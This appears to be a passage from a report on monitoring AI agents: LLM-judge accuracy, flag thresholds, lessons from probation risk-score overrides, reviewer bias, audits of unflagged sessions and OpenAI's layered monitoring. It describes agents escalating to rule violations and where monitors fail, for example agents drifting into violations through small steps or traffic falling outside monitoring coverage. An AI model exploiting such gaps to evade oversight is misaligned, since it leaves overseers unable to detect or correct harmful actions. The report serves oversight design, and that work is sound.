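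Small error rates add up over a checklist. If a judge rates each of six factors correctly 89.4% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all six right only 0.894⁶ = 51% of the time. Human annotators would do so about 55% of the time. An overall judgment may still be right when one rating is wrong, but a developer shouldn't assume that a completed checklist accurately records the transcript.

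Judges are more accurate when asked about one factor at a time. When Peng and colleagues put four or five requirements into one request about a coding transcript, all six judges became less accurate, often by ten percentage points or more. Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote improved accuracy, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

Using a different model as a second judge may not correct the mistakes that remain. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared LLM judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The judges rated essays, chatbot replies and other texts against rubrics, and the researchers compared their answers with human ratings. Neither kind of judge was clearly more accurate:

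| Decision model | Significantly more accurate than an LLM judge | No significant difference | Significantly less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 4 of 27 comparisons | 19 | 4 |
| Decider | 8 of 27 comparisons | 14 | 5 |

The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. But when Jev was confident and wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's doubtful cases to an LLM judge therefore improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds. Screening cases with a cheaper model first can save a developer money, but it may not make the final verdicts much more accurate.

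Peng and colleagues found more variety among judges. The errors of three leading models on coding transcripts overlapped by only about 21%. If that figure is the share of any two models' combined errors that both made, independent errors would overlap by about 7%, so even these judges shared more mistakes than they would by chance. The requirements in this study had clearer answers than many of the ratings in Rao and Callison-Burch's, which may explain some of the difference.

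None of these studies compares a judge's final rating of misbehaviour with the sum of the same judge's item ratings. Psychologists have made this comparison for violence, and all five studies that Heilbrun and colleagues found supported using the final rating alongside the sum. A developer could repeat the test by having an LLM judge rate a list of factors and then the overall risk in sessions with known outcomes. If the overall rating doesn't improve on forecasts made from the sum alone, the developer could save effort by skipping it and adding up the item ratings.

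### From test cases to real traffic

All these tests contain far more misbehaviour than a developer should expect in ordinary use. The last column below shows how many flags would be correct if one case in 1,000 involved misbehaviour and the monitors' error rates stayed the same.

| Monitor | Bad cases in the test | Flags right in the test | Flags right at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chidichimo's computed rule | 12% | 98% | 23% |
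| GPT-6 Astra on the same decisions | 12% | 72% | 2% |
| Felicia and colleagues' judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 50% | 94% | 2% |
| Felicia and colleagues' fixed patterns | 50% | 53% | 0.1% |
| Yang and colleagues' Gemini 2.5 Flash, verdict only | 50% | 70% | 0.2% |

The computed rule looks best, but rows from different studies are not directly comparable because the cases differ. Its 23% also depends on about ten false alarms among 3,697 harmless decisions, and with sampling error alone the true figure could be anywhere from about 14% to 35%. The rule caught only one kind of violation, all by agents running on one model. In the fine-tuning study, a score failed badly after a change of model, so the rule needs testing on other agents before anyone relies on these figures.

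Synthetic cases may favour LLM judges. Felicia and colleagues told the models that wrote their rogue runs exactly when to go wrong, so each run had a clear turning point. A real agent might instead drift into a violation through small, defensible steps, which a judge that is good at spotting turning points could miss. Felicia and colleagues acknowledge that their runs are cleaner than real logs.

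The tests also provide little evidence about forecasting escalation. Chidichimo's rule warns only just before the forbidden act, and Felicia and colleagues' judge usually responds to the rogue step itself. Nghiem and colleagues' score gave advance warning in only four of 24 dangerous training runs. *PreAct-Bench* comes closer to testing forecasting, and an activation probe did worse there than the best LLM monitors, but its early steps were not violations. None of these results therefore shows whether a formula or a judge is better at predicting which minor violations will lead to serious ones.

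## When should a flag lead to action, and who may overrule it?

A developer should act on a flag when the expected harm from doing nothing is greater than the expected harm from acting. The developer therefore needs to estimate the probability of escalation and the harm from each choice.

### The action threshold

Suppose a session has a probability *p* of escalating. If the developer acts and the session was harmless, the false alarm costs *F*. If the developer does nothing and the session escalates, the miss costs *M*. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*F*, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *pM*. Acting is better when

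*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Adding *pF* to both sides and dividing by *F* + *M* gives the threshold:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The threshold is very low for a cheap response, such as having a human read the transcript. If five minutes of a reviewer's time costs $10 and a missed escalation costs $100,000, the threshold is 10 / 100,010, or about 0.01%. A reviewer should read the transcript even if 9,999 out of 10,000 like it are harmless. Withdrawing a model is much more expensive. If an unnecessary withdrawal costs $30 million and leaving a dangerous model in use costs $70 million, the threshold is 30%.

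One score needs several thresholds because each response has different downsides. The next table applies invented values for these downsides to the actuarial score designed earlier for a coding agent. On that score, 1 to 3 meant a 0.015% chance of escalation, 4 to 6 meant 0.1%, 7 to 9 meant 1%, and 10 or more meant 6%.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act above | Scores that qualify |
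|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the transcript | $10 | $100,000 | 0.01% | 1 or more |
| Pause the agent until its user approves | $500 | $100,000 | 0.5% | 7 or more |
| End the session and discard its work | $5,000 | $100,000 | 4.8% | 10 or more |
| Withdraw the model | $30 million | $70 million | 30% | None |

The agent that edited a shared configuration file scored 8, so the developer should pause it and read its transcript but not discard its work. The last row depends on the probability that the model itself is disposed to serious misbehaviour, which a single session's score does not give.

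The cost of a miss should include only the harm that the response could have prevented. If a reviewer reads transcripts a day later and can undo only half the damage, a miss costs $50,000 and the threshold for reading doubles to 0.02%. Transcripts with scores of 1 to 3 are then no longer worth reading.

The formula uses only the ratio of the two harms, meaning how many times worse a miss is than an unnecessary pause. Developers can therefore use it even if nobody can put a figure on the harm of an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers. Anyone who sets a threshold has already chosen a ratio. For example, a developer who pauses agents at a probability of 1% is treating a miss as 99 times as bad as an unnecessary pause. Writing the ratio down lets other people question it. The formula also needs calibrated probabilities, so a monitor that only ranks sessions well is not enough.

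### When reviewers' time is the limit

Reviewers often can't read everything above the threshold. In the example, 100,000 of every million sessions score 1 or more, and reading them all would take more than 8,000 hours. If the reviewers have time for only 2,000 transcripts, they should read those with scores of 7 or more, which include 30 of the 100 sessions that escalate. Their capacity then sets the cut-off, and the developer can use the cost ratio to decide whether to hire more reviewers. Reading the next 2,000 transcripts would cost $20,000, and catching the roughly two escalations in them would save up to $200,000.

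Probability alone is a poor guide to reading order when transcripts differ in length or in what is at stake. Reviewers with limited time should start with the transcripts where each minute prevents the most expected harm:

| Transcript | Chance of escalation | Harm if it escalates | Reading time | Expected harm per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | $100,000 | 5 minutes | $200 |
| B | 0.5% | $1 million | 10 minutes | $500 |

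Transcript B should come first, although it is half as likely to contain an escalation and takes twice as long to read.

A fixed weekly quota also causes problems when the number of dangerous sessions varies. Reviewers spend their time on harmless transcripts when there are few dangerous ones, and leave real cases unread when there are many. A developer can keep some reviewers in reserve for weeks when many sessions score highly.

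### What happens when assessors override a score

When assessors depart from an actuarial score, they usually make the prediction worse. *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted* (Helmus, 2021) reports that Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's 2009 meta-analysis on sexual offending found three studies in which clinicians could adjust a score for anything they considered important in the case, and that accuracy fell in all three. The same researchers had left adjusted scores out of *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2007) because too few studies had tested them. *Years of Predicting Dangerously* reviewed five direct comparisons and concluded that adjustments did not improve accuracy and often reduced it.

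The largest of these studies, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), examined 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. Probation officers scored each person on 15 predictors, and the total put the person in one of four risk levels. Officers then changed the level for 10.6% of people, and about 99% of these changes were upward. For the people whose level changed, the table shows how well the original and revised levels predicted a new arrest within two years.

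| Reason for the override | People | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Policy on sexual offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Most of the loss came from the policy on sexual offences. Officers used it to move 93% of these people to the highest level, so the levels no longer ranked most of them. Because the policy was a blanket rule, its results are weak evidence about expert judgment of individual cases. The first row is a better test of that judgment. The loss there was much smaller, but the officers' judgment still did not improve on the score.

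One likely reason is double counting. The score already includes drug or alcohol problems, which were officers' most common justification for a discretionary override (25%), and criminal history, which about 10% cited.

Overrides have also failed to help when they were rare or mostly downward. The government of Canada's *Exploring inconsistencies between actuarial measures and final decisions* cites a suggested standard under which only 5% to 15% of final ratings should differ from the score, half of them higher and half lower. In a Canadian study that Cohen and colleagues describe, assessors came fairly close to this standard. They overrode 6.5% of 3,646 scores, 144 downward and 93 upward, and the AUC for those people still fell. In a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, the AUC also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

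*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools. In the studies that analysed overridden cases separately, the pooled AUC was 0.674 before the override (95% interval 0.638 to 0.711) and 0.593 after it (0.540 to 0.646).

The study can't show how accurate the overrides would have been if everyone had received the same supervision, because officers kept a closer watch on the people they had moved up. This may have prevented some crimes and made correct overrides look wrong. Closer supervision can also bring more offences to light, which would have the opposite effect. Cohen and colleagues respond to the first concern by noting that 15% of the overridden group were arrested whether one sorts them by the old levels or the new ones. But both classifications describe the same people and the same arrests, so the totals would match however many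 crimes supervision prevented.

*Betting Against the Odds*, a study of 15,744 offenders in Quebec, suggests that assessors override a score when they see a gap between predicting someone's risk and managing it. Some overrides may therefore be decisions about managing risk rather than predictions. An officer might accept that a man has only a 7% chance of a new arrest but consider the possible offence so serious that he needs close supervision anyway. In the formula, this increases *M* and so lowers the threshold. That can be reasonable, but recording it as a higher risk distorts the prediction. A developer can avoid this by letting reviewers choose a stronger response without changing the score.

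### Which overrides to allow

The evidence is against overrides in general, but it doesn't rule out rare, obvious exceptions like Meehl's broken leg example. If a system owner confirms in writing that the agent had permission to delete a directory, it would be a mistake to keep treating the deletion as a violation because the score is high.

Helmus opposes overriding a validated score under any circumstances, but accepts professional judgment where no suitable score exists, as for women who have committed sexual offences. Most monitors of AI agents also lack a suitable score. An LLM judge's suspicion rating has not been validated against recorded outcomes, so studies of probation officers don't justify ranking it above a careful human reader's judgment.

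There is a stronger case for letting reviewers overrule a monitor about what an agent has done than about what it will do. Helmus cites research by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that experts can be expected to do well when their environment is regular, they have had plenty of practice and they quickly learn whether they were right. A reviewer deciding whether an agent has broken a rule can often check the logs or ask the system's owner, and so may learn from mistakes, but a reviewer forecasting what the agent will do next seldom gets such feedback.

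A common compromise allows overrides under three conditions:

- The developer lists the permitted grounds in advance and leaves out anything the score already counts.
- The reviewer writes down the ground, the evidence and the new rating before the outcome is known.
- Someone later compares each override with the outcome.

The American probation system had versions of the first two. It named certain groups for policy overrides, required a full written justification for discretionary ones and had a supervisor approve every request. Predictions still got worse, so approval and paperwork are not enough. If the organisation scored each override afterwards, it could at least learn which grounds to withdraw.

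Downward overrides are fairly easy to check, because the session continues and the developer can see whether it escalates. Suppose reviewers clear 300 sessions with scores of 7 to 9, which normally have a 1% chance of escalating. If the reviewers' reasons were worthless, about three of those sessions should escalate, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean record over 300 overrides is therefore reasonable evidence that the reviewers are using information the score leaves out. If one reason accounts for most of the successful overrides, the developer can add it to the score so that it counts in every session.

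Upward overrides are harder to score because the reviewer usually stops the agent, so the developer would have to continue a copy of the session in a sandbox to see what the agent would have done. A mistaken upward override may only waste some work, while a mistaken downward one could let a serious violation through. A developer could therefore reasonably let any reviewer pause an agent but require a second person's agreement to dismiss a high score.

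More information can improve a prediction if assessors record it in a structured way. Helmus reports that adding a scale of changeable factors to Static-99R improves predictions of sexual reoffending, though usually only slightly. A reviewer who often feels that a score is missing something might do better to propose a new item than to override the score case by case.

### Experts who lean towards their employer

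The person who overrules a score may have a stake in the result. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores.

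The experiment was close to real practice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the participants were experienced professionals who had been offered a two-day workshop on the tests in return for paid consulting work. The files came from four real cases.

The largest difference between prosecution and defence experts' scores was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% without bias.

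The bias was much smaller on Static-99R, which has detailed scoring rules, than on the Psychopathy Checklist, which leaves more to the assessor's judgment. A developer can reduce this kind of bias by defining cues precisely. But a formula can't remove bias from its inputs, so a biased Psychopathy Checklist rating would still distort a VRAG score.

Nobody has run this experiment on AI developers, but their staff have stronger ties to their employer than an expert hired for one case. An employee who decides that a flag is serious might delay a product the company is waiting to release. Other staff may be inclined to treat flags as serious, because finding problems is their job. In court, each side can hire its own expert and challenge the other's, while a company that reviews its own model usually hears from only one side. The company could ask two people to argue opposite conclusions, as in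 court, or hide from reviewers which model produced a transcript and whether its release is near.

Outside evaluators have less to lose from an unwelcome finding. In the summer of 2026, employees of two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had three weeks of deep access to OpenAI's internal monitoring, partly to estimate how much agent activity it covered (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimates that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring, but only about 75% to 94% of another kind of internal traffic was. The Codex figure is close to the 99.9% that OpenAI had published for its coding agents, but the other estimate gives outsiders a reason not to assume that the company's remaining traffic is covered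 as well.

Outsiders can have the same bias, as Murrie and colleagues' experts did. An evaluator who depends on a developer for access, fees or future work may also favour that developer. Evaluators would be more independent if someone other than the developer chose them, their pay did not depend on the result and they could publish their findings. They also need to return after the developer has made changes. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

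### The cases nobody flagged

If reviewers read only flagged transcripts, they can't find out what the monitor missed. They can calculate the share of flags that are correct, but not sensitivity, because that requires knowing how many unflagged transcripts are bad. A monitor with 60 correct flags might have caught all 60 escalations or only 60 out of 600, and the reviewers couldn't tell which.

The problem can grow if the developer adjusts the monitor using only the reviewers' verdicts. The reviewers report false alarms, which are a reason to make the monitor less sensitive, but never misses, which would be a reason to make it more sensitive. The share of correct flags may then rise year after year while the monitor catches fewer escalations.

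The remedy is to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. If reviewers read 5% of them and find two escalations, each stands for 20, so the estimate is

2 / 0.05 = 40 missed escalations

A count of two is so small that chance could easily have made it one or five. The usual 95% interval for this count runs from 0.24 to 7.2, and dividing both limits by 0.05 gives 5 to 144.

| Found in a 5% audit | Estimated number missed | 95% interval |
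|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Up to 60 |
| 2 | 40 | 5 to 144 |
| 10 | 200 | 96 to 368 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 742 to 1,318 |

If the monitor had 60 correct flags and the audit sample contained two misses, which scale up to an estimated 40 overall, the best estimate of the monitor's sensitivity is 60 / (60 + 40), or 60%. The interval runs from 29% to 93%, so the monitor could be very good or quite poor. The audit is still useful, because without it the developer might have assumed that sensitivity was 100%.

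Auditors also miss things. If they recognise only 80% of the escalations they read, finding two implies that about 50 were missed. A transcript that misled the monitor may also mislead the auditor, particularly if both are LLMs.

Auditing 5% of a million transcripts at five minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours. The developer can save time by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are probably most common. Suppose auditors read half of the 20,000 transcripts nearest the threshold and 1% of the other 980,000, which is 19,800 transcripts instead of 50,000. If they find six escalations in the first group, that group contains about 12. If they find none in the second, it could still contain up to 300, because the rule of three gives an upper limit of three discoveries in the sample, and each would represent 100 in the whole group. This plan saves time if most misses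 are near the threshold, but it is worse than a uniform audit at finding misses to which the monitor gave very low scores.

### When the response hides the outcome

An audit can't show whether a halted session would have escalated. If a developer counts halted sessions as harmless, the sessions with the highest risk scores will look the safest in the records.

In the example, 2,000 of every million sessions score 7 or more, and 30 of them would escalate. Suppose the developer pauses all 2,000 and prevents every one of those escalations. The records will then contain no escalations among the high-scoring sessions and 70 among the other 998,000. If the developer refits the score to these records, the cues that identified the dangerous sessions will look like signs of safety. The new score will stop flagging such sessions, and the escalations will return.

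The developer should therefore record the outcome of a halted session as unknown. Letting a random share of low-stakes sessions continue under supervision would supply the missing outcomes, but only slowly. At 10%, 180 sessions with scores of 7 to 9 would continue and about two escalations would be expected, so the developer would have to combine results over many months.

The choice of response also affects how much the developer learns. If a safeguard blocks an agent only when it attempts a forbidden step, the attempt appears in the transcript and the flag counts as a correct forecast. Ending the session at the first warning sign is safer when the next step could do serious damage, but the developer then can't tell whether the flag was correct.

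### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI combines several of these ideas in the monitoring of its own internal agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes four automated layers followed by a human response:

| Layer | What does the checking |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes |
| 1 | A model that reviews the case |
| 2 | An agent that investigates |
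| 3 | An automated investigation |

This arrangement suits the threshold formula because checks that use few resources can have low thresholds, and people need to review only a small share of the traffic. Like any staged review, it can miss real cases at each stage.

To look for such losses, the system sends a random 5% of unflagged cases for later review. As in the audit above, each problem found represents about 20 among the unflagged cases, but this method misses any problem the review doesn't recognise.

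OpenAI also tested the system on recorded incidents, and it rated 79.6% of them urgent. This is the sensitivity at one threshold, so the system may have given the other 20.4% a lower rating rather than missing them. Someone had already found these incidents, so they are probably easier to detect than those nobody noticed. If the review of the random 5% recognised 79.6% of the missed cases it received, each case it found would represent about 25 missed cases instead of 20. The true number could be higher, because cases that one layer of review misses are likely to be difficult for the next.

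To judge whether 79.6% is good, a reader would also need to know how many harmless cases received the same rating and how quickly people responded to it.

### What developers should disclose

GovAI argues that outsiders can't assess offline monitoring from what OpenAI and Anthropic had published by the time of its report, and it knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject. The report, written on a GovAI fellowship, asks companies to disclose four figures:

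- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that the human reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection.

It also asks them to make the synthetic attacks realistic.

The product of the first three figures is the share of attacks the company would act on. If a company monitors 90% of its traffic, 70% of attacks in that traffic reach a human, and reviewers escalate 80% of those, it would act on 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%, of attacks. If it published only that its first monitor flags 95% of synthetic attacks, readers would think the system was much better than it is. The delay determines which harms the company could still prevent. Detection after a day might be soon enough to repair a configuration file, but too late to recover stolen data.

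GovAI's list mostly covers missed attacks. Companies could also report the share of flags that turn out to be right, the results of random audits with uncertainty intervals, and the number of overrides in each direction and their outcomes. Detailed figures might help someone trying to avoid detection, so a company could publish totals and give the breakdown only to outside evaluators.

OpenAI began disclosing more about misalignment in September 2026, when it introduced a voluntary reporting framework and published six reports on behaviour it had observed over the previous six months, according to its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Outsiders can learn from such reports what can go wrong, but to work out how often it happens, they also need the number of sessions monitored and an estimate of how many cases the monitoring missed.
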